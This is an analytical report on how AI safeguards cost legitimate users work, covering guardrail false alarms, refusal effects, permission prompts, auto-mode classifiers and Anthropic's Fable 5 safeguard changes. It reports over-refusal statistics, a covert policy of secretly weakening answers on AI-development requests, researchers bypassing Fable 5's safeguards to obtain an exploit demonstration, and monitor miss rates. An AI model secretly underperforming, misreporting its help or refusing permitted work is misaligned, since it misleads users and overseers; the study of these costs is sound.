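False alarms are easier to measure on ordinary tasks that contain no trap. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents*, attached six guardrails, all built by other teams, to a simulated household robot and gave it about 300 harmless chores. With the model DeepSeek-V3.2 planning its actions, the robot completed 61.87% of the chores with no guardrail, 59.20% with the mildest one, and 45.15% with a version of EMBGuard that reads each plan before the robot moves. That version wrongly stopped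 26.76% of the chores.

The published percentages fit a set of 299 chores, which makes it possible to follow the false alarms through:

1. Without a guardrail, the robot completed 185 chores.
2. EMBGuard wrongly stopped 80 chores.
3. If those 80 were typical, the robot would have completed 61.87% of them, or about 49.
4. With EMBGuard on, the robot completed 135 chores, which is 50 fewer.

The expected and actual losses match almost exactly, as they should if every false alarm ended the chore. In the formula, f is 80/299 and L is 50/80 of a chore, so f × L is 16.7 percentage points. L is less than a whole chore because the robot would have failed some of the stopped chores anyway.

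A better robot would therefore lose more completed chores to the same guardrail. If it could complete 95% of the chores unaided, the same 80 false alarms would stop it from finishing about 76 that it otherwise would have. A loss measured on a weak agent can understate the loss on a stronger one, even if the guardrail makes the same mistakes.

RoboSafe, the strictest of the six guardrails, can propose a corrected action instead of ending the chore. With GPT-4o as the planner, it intercepted 91% of the 300 harmless chores and left 27 untouched. The robot completed 34, so at least seven succeeded after an interception. That is still far fewer than the nearly two thirds it completed without a guardrail.

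### How recovery reduces the loss

In *CURA*, Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues (2026) measured recovery on a larger scale, with an agent that operates a desktop computer. Their monitor checks for signs that the agent is about to fail, such as repeated actions or remarks about going in circles, rather than for harm. Its false alarms still interrupt good work, as a safeguard's do.

The agent fully solved 290 of 361 tasks by itself. At the setting the team used for recovery, the monitor raised a false alarm on 46 of those 290. The team ran these tasks again with a stronger model, Claude Opus 5, ready to step in when the alarm sounded, and 38 of the 46 succeeded. The published counts allow a comparison of three ways to respond:

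| Response to an alarm | Tasks fully solved, of 361 |
|---|---|
| Ignore it | 290 (80.3%) |
| Stop the task | 244 (67.6%) |
| Call in the stronger model, counting only tasks the agent had solved before | 282 (78.1%) |
| Call in the stronger model, counting all tasks | 305 (84.5%) |

Stopping at every alarm would lose all 46 tasks, while calling for help loses eight. L for a false alarm on a task the agent would have solved thus falls from one whole task to about 0.17. (The 67.6% is calculated from the counts. Kumar and colleagues report 72.3% for stopping at a stricter setting with fewer false alarms.)

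The last row is higher because 23 tasks that the agent had failed also succeeded on the second attempt. The team cautions that chance differences between runs could explain about 13 of these. Recovery also costs extra because it used the stronger model on roughly a quarter of the tasks. An operator without a better model should expect to recover fewer tasks.

One of the agent's 71 failures occurred when the model provider's content filter ended the run, although the benchmark consists of ordinary desktop tasks and was not designed to test the filter. That is one task in 361, or 0.28%, but a single event is compatible with a true rate anywhere from almost zero to about 1.5%. The agent might also have failed that task without the filter.

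Recovery also matters when the guardrail's alarm is correct. In *S³*, Xiao, Wang and Sun (2026) gave an agent jobs that mixed harmless work with a hazard, such as putting a book on a table and then pouring water onto a television. They introduced the hazards in six ways, including malicious instructions hidden in a tool's output. When the guardrail blocked whatever it detected, the agent completed the harmless part in 0% to 14.8% of runs, depending on the type of hazard. With a recovery step, the range was 97.8% to 100%.

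When a guardrail finds hidden instructions, recovery means deleting the planted text and letting the agent continue. Legitimate users may not know that a web page or file contains an attack, and they lose their work if the guardrail ends the job. The false positive rate does not include this loss, because the guardrail correctly detected an attack.

Recovery increased the number of guardrail checks per job from 1–9 to 10–16, partly because jobs that continue need more checks than jobs that stop. Xiao and colleagues don't report how much time the extra checks added. They built the benchmark themselves and acknowledge that some of the safety rules were tailored to its hazards, so recovery would probably work less well on unfamiliar hazards.

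### Seconds, tokens and misleading averages

Even a guardrail that blocks nothing takes time to check each action. *StepGuard* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured this time on AgentDojo, a benchmark of agent tasks in settings such as banking. The paper's guardrail took about 0.6 seconds per check and made 4.22 checks per task, for a total of 2.53 seconds. That was 7.24% of the task time, which implies tasks of about 35 seconds. The guardrail also generated about 825 tokens per task. A competing guardrail, ShieldAgent, took 5.25 seconds per task because it made more checks and each one was slower.

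These seconds count toward o, and their total grows with the number of actions. If each check takes 0.6 seconds, an agent that makes 200 tool calls would spend two minutes on checks.

Zheng and colleagues also compared the completion of benign tasks on three benchmarks, changing only the guardrail:

| Benchmark | No guardrail | StepGuard | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | 89.7% | 90.7% | +1.0 points |
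| AgentDyn | 73.3% | 66.7% | −6.6 points |
| AgentHarm | 70.9% | 52.8% | −18.1 points |

The paper's abstract gives the loss as 2.8 points, the average of the first two rows. Including AgentHarm, a benchmark built around harmful requests that also scores benign tasks, would raise the average to 7.9. The team discusses the AgentHarm result openly in the paper, but someone who reads only the abstract would underestimate the loss.

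Average times can also mislead because they include runs that the guardrail cut short. In the household robot study, runs with one version of the guardrail Llama Guard took 0.91 times as long as runs without it, and a guardrail that stopped every run immediately would look faster still. Time per completed chore avoids this problem. RoboSafe made the average run with GPT-4o 4.45 times as long, but the robot also completed far fewer chores, so the time per completed chore rose roughly 25-fold.

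### Who builds the guardrail and who waits

Most of these researchers tested their own guardrail. They chose the tasks, the settings and the result to put in the abstract, and they had an incentive to keep improving the guardrail until it did well on their tests. The household robot study is an exception, and *Ajar* (Sharma, Lin and colleagues, 2026) mostly is too. It compared five defences, including Claude Code's auto mode, on AgentDojo's 97 benign tasks. Two of the defences left the agent with almost the same amount of unnecessary access, but the completion rate was 37 percentage points higher with the slightly stricter one. How tightly a guardrail restricts an agent is therefore a poor guide to how much work it prevents.

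The effect can also depend on the agent, so a result from one coding agent may not hold for another. *SkillGuard* (2026) reports that one guardrail left task success unchanged in Gemini CLI and Claude Code but lowered it in Codex.

Artificial test conditions can create losses that real users wouldn't have. In *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026), a guardrail seemed to block 11 of 54 benign tasks. A case-by-case review found that five of those blocks occurred only because the researchers' model of the system treated reading a file as writing to it. Correcting the error raised the completion rate from 79.6% to 88.9%.

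Simulations can also hide losses. In the experiment by Sankar and colleagues, some customer-service rules require the customer to confirm a change before the agent makes it. A simulated customer replies immediately, but a real one may have closed the window or gone to lunch, and the experiment cannot record an order delayed until the next morning.

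## Re-prompting, rework and interruptions among people at work

Real people rephrase a refused request, go elsewhere or give up, whereas simulated customers keep waiting for the agent. Researchers can see some of this behaviour in WildChat and in LMSYS-Chat-1M, a similar public collection from another free chatbot website. There is less evidence from workplaces, and it mostly concerns coding agents.

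### What people do after a refusal

Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, estimated how much a refusal changes the chance that the user sends another message. Simply comparing how often users continue after refusals and after answers would be misleading, because models refuse risky prompts more often, and people who send risky prompts tend to leave early whatever the reply. Kireyev instead used the randomness in models' replies, since a model may refuse a prompt in one conversation and answer the same prompt in another. The study compared such near-identical prompts and adjusted for the remaining differences in content and risk.

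Thirteen samples, each covering one model on one website, were large enough for a precise estimate. In seven of them, a refusal lowered the chance of another message by 3 to 17 percentage points. The other six showed no clear effect. The adjustment greatly affects the estimates. For the model Koala-13B, it reduced the gap from 21 points to 3, which is too small to distinguish from zero.

A language model then sorted the messages that users sent after a refusal. Of those that contained any text, 58% repeated or rephrased the request, and another 20% tried to pressure or trick the model into complying. These percentages leave out everyone who sent nothing. Kireyev's counts for the 13 samples add up to 22,242 refused conversations, and the user sent another message in only 3,046 of them. As shares of all refused conversations, the responses look quite different:

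| What the user did next | Share of refused conversations |
|---|---|
| Sent nothing more in that conversation | 86.3% |
| Repeated or rephrased the request | 6.9% |
| Tried to pressure or trick the model | 2.3% |
| Sent a blank message, which makes the model reply again | 1.8% |
| Changed the subject, complained or did something else | 2.6% |

The true re-prompting rate is higher than 6.9%, because many users also pasted their request into a new conversation. In the three largest WildChat samples, 77% to 84% of the closely matched pairs of prompts came from the same IP address, so one person probably sent both.

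Not everyone in the first row left because of the refusal, since people also leave once they have a good answer. By Kireyev's estimates, weighted by the number of refusals in each sample, about 19% of these conversations would have continued if the model had answered, compared with the 14% that did. The refusal therefore ended about one in eighteen of these conversations.

More messages can also be a bad sign. In the GPT-3.5 sample, 41% of the messages after a refusal were blank, and in a spot check, the model often produced the refused content on the next try. A company that measured engagement by counting messages would include these blank messages.

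All of the prompts scored above a low threshold on OpenAI's moderation tool, and some were obvious jailbreak attempts, so a provider may have meant to refuse many of them. The models date from 2023 to 2025, and Kireyev notes that the users were largely enthusiasts and testers. A penetration tester with a deadline has more reason to persist than someone trying out a free chatbot.

The study also doesn't measure whether users came back the next day, which the term a in the cost formula depends on. WildChat's timestamps and scrambled internet addresses would allow a rough check, but LMSYS-Chat-1M has neither. Kireyev cites a 2020 study of a bank's chatbot in which about 45% of the customers who stopped using it for good had had only one failed exchange beforehand. That figure doesn't show how many customers left because of the failure, since it doesn't include the share who had one failure and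 stayed.

### Telling a re-prompt from ordinary conversation

People often rephrase and refine their requests. In *MonitrLLM* (2026), a study in which users reported how their conversations had gone, 80% of coding conversations included a follow-up request. Across all topics, users described 30% of conversations with follow-ups as failures, compared with 12% of those that ended after one exchange. Follow-ups are therefore a sign of trouble, but usually not of trouble caused by a safeguard. One user who gave up after a long coding session blamed the work of troubleshooting, not a refusal.

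Estimated refusal rates in these logs vary widely. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) found refusals in under 1% of sampled WildChat replies and about 2.5% of LMSYS replies, and concluded that users' feedback mostly concerned poor answers. *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants* (2025) found at least one refusal in 138 of 450 WildChat conversations about programming (30.7%).

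Much of the gap comes from what the two studies counted. The second counted conversations, which may each contain many replies. Its researchers had labelled the conversations for users' mistaken beliefs about what a chatbot can do. They detected refusals by searching for phrases such as "I cannot" and "I don't have access to", which a model also uses when it can't draw a picture or open a file. The refusal rate was 62.9% in conversations where users wanted something other than text.

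A company with its own logs can avoid this confusion by recording when a safeguard fires, but it still has to decide which later messages count as re-prompts. Kireyev's categories would work if the company also applied them to unflagged conversations, because 83% of follow-up messages after an answer repeated or refined the request, a larger share than after a refusal. The largest increases after a refusal were in attempts to get around it, from 6.5% to 19.5%, and complaints, from 1% to 8.1%.

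### Partial answers and explanations

Experiments can show whether the wording of a refusal changes how people react. In *Let Them Down Easy!*, Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025) asked 480 people to rate pre-written replies to requests that might be innocent or harmful. The replies ranged from a flat "I can't answer that" to a full answer. Participants played a role, such as a humorist collecting classic jokes for a book.

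Participants liked full answers best and partial answers second best. Partial answers, which give general information without usable detail and never mention refusing, lowered ratings of qualities such as helpfulness and satisfaction less than half as much as flat refusals did. Refusals that gave a reason or suggested another topic fell in between. Whether the assigned motive was innocent or harmful made almost no difference.

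Partial answers may be popular partly because nothing in them indicates what is missing. A reader who doesn't notice the gap has no reason to rephrase the request, so re-prompting would fall. But someone who builds on an incomplete answer may have to redo the work later. Participants rated each reply immediately and did no work with it, so the experiment can't show whether partial answers reduce users' extra work or only delay it.

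Explanations seem to help less when refusals are frequent. *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (Nahar, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 599 people saw a system's replies to 18 questions. Some groups saw two refusals and others four, with or without a short reason. On a scale from 1 to 5, giving a reason raised satisfaction with refusals from 1.23 to 1.91 when there were two, but only from 1.24 to 1.41 when there were four, and the smaller rise could be due to chance. If safety refusals work the same way, a better message would do little for a biologist who gets several refusals a day. But the reasons in this experiment concerned missing or conflicting information, and people may react differently when a system refuses because they might be dangerous.

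Participants were also more satisfied with wrong answers than with refusals, even though they rated the wrong answers as less accurate than the correct ones. Satisfaction scores could therefore understate the harm of falling back to a weaker model. If that model gives a confident wrong answer instead of a refusal, users could be more satisfied even though their work gets worse.

### Why a prompt that users nearly always approve protects little

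Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, up from the 93% that Anthropic reported in its earlier post on auto mode. If nearly all commands are safe, a careful reviewer will approve nearly all of them, so the high rate doesn't prove that people have stopped reading. Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents before starting a job, but a plan is also easier to disagree with than a single command.

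An experiment that Anthropic commissioned gives more direct evidence. A research vendor paid 1,053 professional testers to work on coding tasks in Claude Code. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected the command. The auto mode classifier, given the same commands, blocked 937 (89%), including 800 that testers had approved. It let through six that testers had rejected.

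Testers who saw the dangerous command early in a session rejected it about 17% of the time, compared with about 5% for those who had already answered 50 or more prompts. This fits the idea that people pay less attention as they answer more prompts. But each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the comparison is between different people, and those who reached 50 prompts may be the ones who click fastest. The testers were also working in a test environment, so they had less reason to be careful than developers working on their own code.

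A rough calculation shows that such prompts can take a lot of time for little protection. Suppose that one command in 1,000 is dangerous, each prompt takes ten seconds to answer, and users catch 13.6% of the dangerous commands. They would answer about 7,350 prompts, which would take about 20 hours, for every dangerous command they stopped. A classifier that catches 89% of dangerous commands would stop one for about every 1,120 commands it checked. If it wrongly blocked 0.4% of safe commands, the rate Anthropic measured on its employees' work, it would also block four or five safe commands for each dangerous one it stopped.

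Someone sitting at the screen loses ten seconds when an agent asks a question, but if the agent asks just after the user leaves for a meeting, it does nothing until the user returns. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* reports that at the payroll company Gusto, work that spanned several code repositories used to stall while the agent waited for permission to open folders.

Users find ways to avoid the prompts, which lowers both the overhead and the protection. Anthropic found in June 2026 that nearly half of active command-line users had written a rule that approves some commands automatically. Most of these rules were broad enough to let the agent run almost anything, for example by putting the command inside a Python program. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off altogether. An experiment that compares auto mode with carefully read prompts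 would therefore use a baseline that hardly exists in practice.

### Sandboxes and automatic reviewers

A sandbox removes the need for most permission prompts by limiting what an agent can reach. The operator decides in advance which folders the agent may change and which websites it may contact, and the agent works freely within those limits. *Running Codex safely at OpenAI* (OpenAI, 2026) describes how the company's own staff use its coding agent, Codex, in such a sandbox. Codex can read and write in approved folders and contact approved websites, but it needs permission to contact unfamiliar sites and is blocked from some others. Rules let common harmless commands run outside the sandbox without a prompt.

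When Codex needs to cross the sandbox boundary, a second agent called Auto-review reads the planned action and recent context. It can approve low-risk actions by itself, as well as riskier ones the user has clearly authorised. OpenAI logs how often the network sandbox blocks an action or triggers a permission request, and uses the logs to adjust the rules. It hasn't published the counts, so outsiders can't tell how many interruptions remain.

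Anthropic calls sandboxes safe but high-maintenance, because someone has to configure each new capability, and a task that needs the network or the rest of the computer breaks the isolation. This configuration work is part of the overhead o, although it may fall on an administrator who never appears in the agent's logs.

Auto mode relies on a reviewer instead. Reading files and editing code inside the project need no review, since the user can undo such edits. Shell commands, web requests and changes outside the project go to the classifier, which works in two stages:

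1. A fast filter answers yes or no and leans towards blocking. On 10,000 tool calls by Anthropic's employees, it flagged 8.5% of the harmless ones.
2. If the filter flags an action, the classifier looks at it again and reasons before deciding. This lowers the share of harmless calls blocked to 0.4%.

The second stage also lets through more actions that the classifier should stop. Anthropic tested it on 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what an employee wanted, and the share missed rose from 6.6% after the first stage to 17% after both. With so few cases, the true rate after both stages could be from about 9% to 30%.

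An outside test produced far worse numbers. BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, a secondary account, reports that the testers built 128 scenarios that varied how much damage an action could do and how risky its setting was. Claude Opus, with human checks, then judged 253 actions.

| Test of auto mode | Actions missed that it should have blocked | Other actions wrongly blocked |
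|---|---|---|
| Employees' tool calls (Anthropic) | Not measured | 0.4% |
| 52 real cases of overreach (Anthropic) | 17% | Not measured |
| One dangerous command per paid tester (Anthropic) | 11% | Not measured |
| 128 constructed scenarios (BestHub) | 81.0% | 19.8% |

Part of the disagreement arises because the 81.0% counts actions that auto mode never sends to the classifier as misses. On the 160 actions of the kind it does send, the miss rate was 70.3% and the wrongful-block rate was 31.9%. The rest of the disagreement probably comes from the mix of actions. An ordinary working day contains thousands of commands that nobody would question, which keeps the wrongful-block rate low, while the constructed scenarios are largely borderline cases. The 0.4% figure is more relevant for a developer who mostly edits and tests code, but it is probably too low for an administrator who changes shared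 servers all day.

At 0.4% per call, a session with 26 reviewed calls has about a 10% chance of at least one wrongful block, if errors are independent. Gusto found a denial in roughly 10% of its sessions. That figure isn't evidence that the classifier does useful work or that it avoids slowing legitimate tasks, although Anthropic presents it as evidence of both. The company would have to check whether the denials were correct and what happened to the task afterwards.

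A wrongful block usually leads to only a single retry, according to Anthropic. The exception is an agent that runs unattended. If it reaches the number of blocks at which auto mode would normally prompt the user, the program stops because no user is there to respond. A job left running overnight may be unfinished in the morning.

### Computing rework for flagged and unflagged sessions

None of the studies reviewed here attributes rework or unfinished tasks among people at work to a particular safeguard. Kireyev isolates the effect of refusals on real users but measures only whether they send another message. The studies that track work to completion don't record safeguards. Making the attribution would require one company to record both safeguards and work outcomes, and it could use the software industry's existing definition of rework.

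DORA, Google's research programme on software delivery, defines the deployment rework rate as the share of deployments (releases of new code into live use) that are unplanned work to fix bugs. *A history of DORA's software delivery metrics* (Harvey, 2026) explains that DORA had long measured the share of deployments that cause failures, and that its researchers came to see this figure as a stand-in for rework. In 2024 they added a direct measure. CD Foundation defines the rate more narrowly, as the share of deployments that are unplanned and follow a problem in live use.

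DORA's rate describes a whole team, so a company that wants to study a safeguard has to trace each fix back to the session that produced the faulty code:

1. Record for each session whether a safeguard fired, and which one.
2. Link the session to the code changes that came out of it.
3. Follow every change for the same period, say 60 days, and note whether it needed an unplanned fix.
4. Calculate the share of changes that needed a fix, separately for sessions with and without a flag.

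With invented numbers, the result might look like this:

| | Sessions with a flag | Sessions without a flag |
|---|---|---|
| Changes deployed | 40 | 960 |
| Changes that later needed a fix | 6 | 96 |
| Rework rate | 15% | 10% |

The rework rate is 50% higher in the flagged sessions than in the others, which amounts to two extra fixes. If each fix is one deployment, those two fixes would raise the team's overall DORA rework rate only from 9.1% to 9.3% (102 of 1,102 deployments). A company that watches only its overall rate could miss a large effect on a few people.

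The table also leaves out work that never shipped. Ten more flagged sessions that ended with nothing to deploy would not change the rework rate, however much time people spent on them. The company needs to report the share of sessions that led to a finished change alongside the rework rate. Flagged sessions also contain different work from unflagged ones, so the five-point difference in this example can't yet be attributed to the safeguard.

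### More code, but not as much finished software

Two large studies of AI coding tools show that counts of how much people produce can be misleading, although comparing those counts with and without a safeguard would be simpler.

He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, followed 802 developers at a software company whose chief technology officer had ordered a doubling of output with AI. The number of pull requests (proposed code changes) per developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. The researchers' preferred estimate of the gain from adopting AI was smaller, a factor of 1.46. It compares each developer's output before and after adoption and adjusts for changes that affected everyone in the same month.

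Developers did not revert a larger share of changes, and fixes after acceptance did not rise either. But the number of pull requests per reviewer doubled. The share that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from 39% to 21%. The median reviewer approved about twice as many changes without comment. Under pressure, reviewers behaved rather like users facing a long run of permission prompts. The revert rate may have stayed flat because quality held up, or because fewer people were looking for faults.

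In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) traced the gains from AI tools, from code to finished products, among more than 100,000 developers on the code-hosting site GitHub. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from a year earlier. Adopting successive generations of tools raised the number of commits, or saved sets of changes, by 180%. The number of projects developers worked on rose by 50%, and releases of finished software rose by only 30%. In four large app marketplaces, more new apps appeared, but their total use did not grow. The researchers think this is because people still have to review, combine and release the code, and these steps have become the bottleneck.

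The same bottleneck affects how much finished work a safeguard prevents. In these results, releases grew by about the fourth root of the growth in commits (2.8^0.25 ≈ 1.3). If the relationship also held in reverse, which it may not, a safeguard that cut commits by 10% would cut releases by less than 3%. A safeguard that held up reviews or releases, where people are already short of time, could prevent much more finished work than its flag rate suggests. These possibilities are a reason to measure finished work directly.

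It is also a reason for caution about the one figure that links a safeguard change to output at work. Anthropic reports that among team and enterprise customers who adopted auto mode, users of the mode "ship about 25% more PRs" (pull requests). The company doesn't explain how it made the comparison. If it compared auto mode users with everyone else, the difference may reflect the busiest developers switching first. He and colleagues found this pattern with AI tools in general. Early adopters had produced far more pull requests than their coworkers even before adopting, so the researchers avoided comparing the two groups' output directly. Even a real 25% rise in pull requests could mean a much smaller rise in finished software.

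### Timing real tasks

A randomised trial avoids the bias that arises when people choose their own tools. The evaluation organisation METR ran one with experienced open-source developers, who worked on real tasks from their own projects and were randomly allowed or forbidden to use AI on each task. Demirer and colleagues cite the result, published in 2025, that AI tools made the developers 19% less productive. Coding agents have improved a great deal since then, so the figure is no guide to their current effect. The design is still useful because it times work that people needed to do anyway, and the tasks done with and without access to AI otherwise differ only by chance.

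A developer of AI models could run the same kind of trial on a safeguard. Participants would list their upcoming tasks and define what counts as finished before they learned which version of the model they would get. Both versions would look the same, and only one would have the safeguard on. The researchers would record how long each task took to meet the agreed standard, including time spent rephrasing requests or working without the model. They would then follow the finished work for a few weeks to count repairs.

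Such a trial would have to recruit people whose tasks are often flagged. Suppose that tasks take two hours on average and each flag wastes half an hour. If the safeguard flags 5% of tasks, the average task takes 1.5 minutes (1.25%) longer. Programming tasks vary so much in length that a trial would need thousands of them to detect a difference that small. Among security engineers who get a flag on 40% of their tasks, the average delay would be 12 minutes (10%), which a trial of realistic size has a much better chance of detecting.

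## Field reports and changes to safeguards after release

Until someone runs such a trial, users' complaints are often the first evidence that a safeguard is obstructing work. Fable 5 has an unusually full record of complaints and the changes that followed them. In under three months, Anthropic tightened some of its safeguards, loosened others and replaced one that users were not meant to notice.

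| Date in 2026 | What changed | Effect on legitimate users |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Fable 5 launches with a wide safety margin, 30-day data retention and a hidden limit on AI-development requests | Many harmless requests go to Opus 4.8 |
| 10–11 June | Anthropic announces visible fallback in place of the hidden limit | Users can see the restriction, but may meet more false positives |
| 12 June | Anthropic suspends the model after US export controls | No access |
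| 1 July | The model returns with an additional cybersecurity classifier | More flags on routine coding |
| 7 August | Anthropic narrows the biology classifier | Far fewer flags on health and school questions |
| 1 September | Fable 5.1 arrives with looser cybersecurity safeguards, and eligible customers get zero retention | Fewer flags on security work, and access for some firms that had held back |

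### The first complaints

Anthropic expected complaints when it launched Fable 5, because it had tuned the safeguards cautiously in order to release the model sooner.

Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen* reports that the question "What is protein?" triggered a switch to Opus the day after launch. By the time the article appeared, the same question got a normal answer. Anthropic may have adjusted the classifier in between, or the classifier may handle the same question inconsistently. Similar problems arose in security work. In the test for Tessl, for example, Fable 5 refused to check a web application for vulnerabilities before it went online.

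*Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that at least one Anthropic employee thought the safeguards were too strict. Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who had joined the company a month earlier, praised the model but called its safeguards "a little too trigger-happy for launch".

### A safeguard that users could not see

The loudest complaints were about a safeguard that nobody could have noticed from using the model. Anthropic disclosed in the original system card that Fable 5 would give deliberately weaker help with frontier AI development, such as building the systems that train large language models. Fable 5 itself would still answer these requests, without notifying the user. Anthropic said it was concerned that Fable 5 could speed up other developers whose models pose similar risks but may lack comparable safeguards.

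Anthropic rewrote this passage on 11 June, and the current card describes only the visible replacement. Willison (2026) and Zvi, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, quote the original, which gives three examples of how the safeguard could weaken an answer. Prompt modification changes the text the model receives. Steering vectors shift the model's internal activations, and so its behaviour, in a chosen direction. Parameter-efficient fine-tuning adds or adjusts a small number of weights.

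Anthropic estimated that the hidden safeguard alone would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. At launch, it put fallbacks of all kinds at under 5% of sessions. Some press reports quote 0.05%, which matches neither figure. Anthropic published a 0.05% rate for an earlier system, the weapons classifiers it ran in shadow deployment on Claude Sonnet 4.5.

The concentration of weakened answers in a few organisations matters more to the people affected than the 0.03% average. If 0.1% of organisations receive all the weakened answers and send 0.1% of all requests, the safeguard affects 30% of their requests, or 3% if they are heavy users who send 1% of all requests. A laboratory that trains language models could therefore have received weakened answers every day, even with an average of 0.03%.

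The 0.03% also includes both correct and mistaken detections. Kotlikov, in *Fable 5 Considered Harmful*, objects that the model would sabotage its own work whenever it classified a prompt as one that might compete with Anthropic. If that classification were wrong, the user would see only a poor answer and would probably blame the model or the prompt, so Anthropic would get no complaint that revealed the mistake. The critics Goldman quotes object to the policy, but none describes a particular answer that the safeguard weakened.

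A hidden safeguard can also do more damage than its developer intends. Anthropic reports that early prototypes of one such safeguard made the model's reasoning fail repeatedly. The company tracked these failures during development because they came with signs of apparent distress in the model, and it found no increase in these signs in the launched version. But a user who encountered such a failure could not have distinguished it from an ordinary fault.

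Anthropic announced the reversal late on 10 June. *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) reproduces the company's explanation that people can probe a visible safeguard to find out what gets past it, so it has to be more robust and takes longer to build. Anthropic had thought that a hidden safeguard could be narrower, with very few false positives, and ready sooner. It called this "the wrong tradeoff" and apologised. It also told Goldman that users might meet more false positives while it refined the replacement.

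The reversal may therefore have raised the flag rate and still helped users. In an invented example with 10,000 requests, a hidden safeguard wrongly weakens three answers, and users spend two hours on each looking for a fault that isn't there. A visible safeguard wrongly flags twelve requests, but users lose only ten minutes on each because they know at once to try another model. The visible safeguard makes four times as many mistakes, but users lose two hours in total instead of six.

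In February 2026, OpenAI also began sending some requests for GPT-5.3-Codex, its coding model, to the older and weaker GPT-5.2 when it suspected a cybersecurity risk. A fault misrouted other requests. A programmer who gets a worse answer than usual can't tell from the answer alone whether the cause was a safeguard, a routing fault or the model's ordinary variation.

### Tighter in July, looser from August

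On 12 June, the US government applied export controls that barred Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. Fable 5 stayed offline for 19 days.

The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code demonstrating an exploit. Anthropic then gave the same tasks to other models. Several weaker ones, including Opus 4.8, found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tested could write the same demonstration, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic concluded that the technique got past the safeguards only for borderline behaviour that they blocked as a precaution. Its newest models were offline at the time,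 which gave it an interest in calling the problem minor.

Anthropic nevertheless trained a classifier that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases, and Fable 5 returned with it on 1 July. Anthropic warned that the classifier would also flag harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, but gave no figure for the increase. Flagged requests go to Opus 4.8, one of the models that could find the same vulnerabilities. If Anthropic's account of the bypass is right, the new classifier added little protection against this technique and interrupted programmers more often. It may still have been worthwhile if it helped end the suspension.

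it-daily's *False Positives* reported that programmers soon complained on Reddit that ordinary development tasks kept falling back to Opus 4.8. Such posts are weak evidence by themselves, but they agree with Mercor's before-and-after test, in which the relaunched model did worse mainly at finding faults in running software. Only the test gives an idea of how large the effect was.

The first announced loosening was the update to the biology classifier on 7 August. Anthropic had asked experts inside and outside the company to comment on the new rules, and it expected the change to help clinicians and people with everyday health questions. Anthropic still blocked professional biology requests, because legitimate and harmful work in that field can look alike. For example, scientists developed the blood-pressure drug captopril by isolating components of snake venom that make blood pressure crash.

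Anthropic has since introduced a trusted access program for professional biologists instead of loosening its public classifier. The Life Sciences Verification Program gives vetted professionals models with more permissive biology safeguards. Security users got a broader change in September, when Fable 5.1 began to allow searches for vulnerabilities in source code.

### Data retention, a cost without flags

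Flag counts don't measure the use lost because of the 30-day retention rule. If a bank's 10,000 employees would each have sent Fable 5 twenty requests a day, but its lawyers reject the rule, the model receives 200,000 fewer requests a day. The number of flags stays the same, or falls if some of those requests would have been flagged.

The rule applies on every platform that offers the model, including other companies' clouds. False positives can add to the burden, because Anthropic may keep an exchange for up to two years if its classifiers flag a potential violation of its usage policy, according to CX Today's *Fable 5’s Double Exposure*. One mistaken flag on a confidential document could therefore harm a law firm regardless of the quality of the answer.

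Some organisations immediately limited their use of the model or declined to test it. CX Today cites reports that Microsoft restricted its employees' use of Fable 5 while its lawyers reviewed the rule. The lawyers were concerned about customer data and confidential information. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that the ARC Prize Foundation, which tests abstract reasoning in AI models, declined to run its verified evaluations. The foundation did not want Anthropic to retain the private questions used in them. Its decision also affected everyone who wanted an independent score for the model.

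Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* acknowledges that many enterprises, especially in regulated industries, found it difficult to use models that require data retention. Some of the difficulty is administrative or legal, so a better classifier would not solve it. A company that adds a vendor that stores sensitive data may have to notify all its customers and change their contracts, and strict rules can govern who may read privileged legal material or reports on drug safety.

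Anthropic still wanted to detect attacks spread over many requests, so it didn't simply drop the rule. Enterprise customers also benefit from the monitoring, because some attackers use credentials stolen from them.

Its answer, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, separates the monitoring from the storage. The steps are roughly these:

1. The customer stores its activity data in its own cloud account and controls the encryption keys.
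2. Anthropic's automated systems analyse a rolling window of that data for signs of serious misuse or stolen credentials.
3. If they find a suspicious pattern, the alert goes to the customer.
4. The customer's own staff, who already have permission to read the material, decide whether the alert is justified.

The arrangement doesn't change the model's behaviour or price, but it moves some of the overhead to the customer. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* notes that customers pay their cloud provider for storing and moving the data. They also pay the people who review the alerts. Some will consider this worth the money. One firm that Anthropic quotes expects to use AI in sensitive parts of its business where it couldn't before, although a company's launch announcement is unlikely to quote dissatisfied customers. Anthropic's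 competitors face the same pressure, and OpenAI had introduced a similar policy in August, according to The Stack.

Anthropic planned to introduce the system in phases from autumn 2026 and gave eligible customers zero retention on Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 in the meantime. It says it consulted more than 100 customers, including every US bank that regulators consider important to the global financial system. It hasn't said how many organisations had avoided Fable 5, or how much they would have used it.

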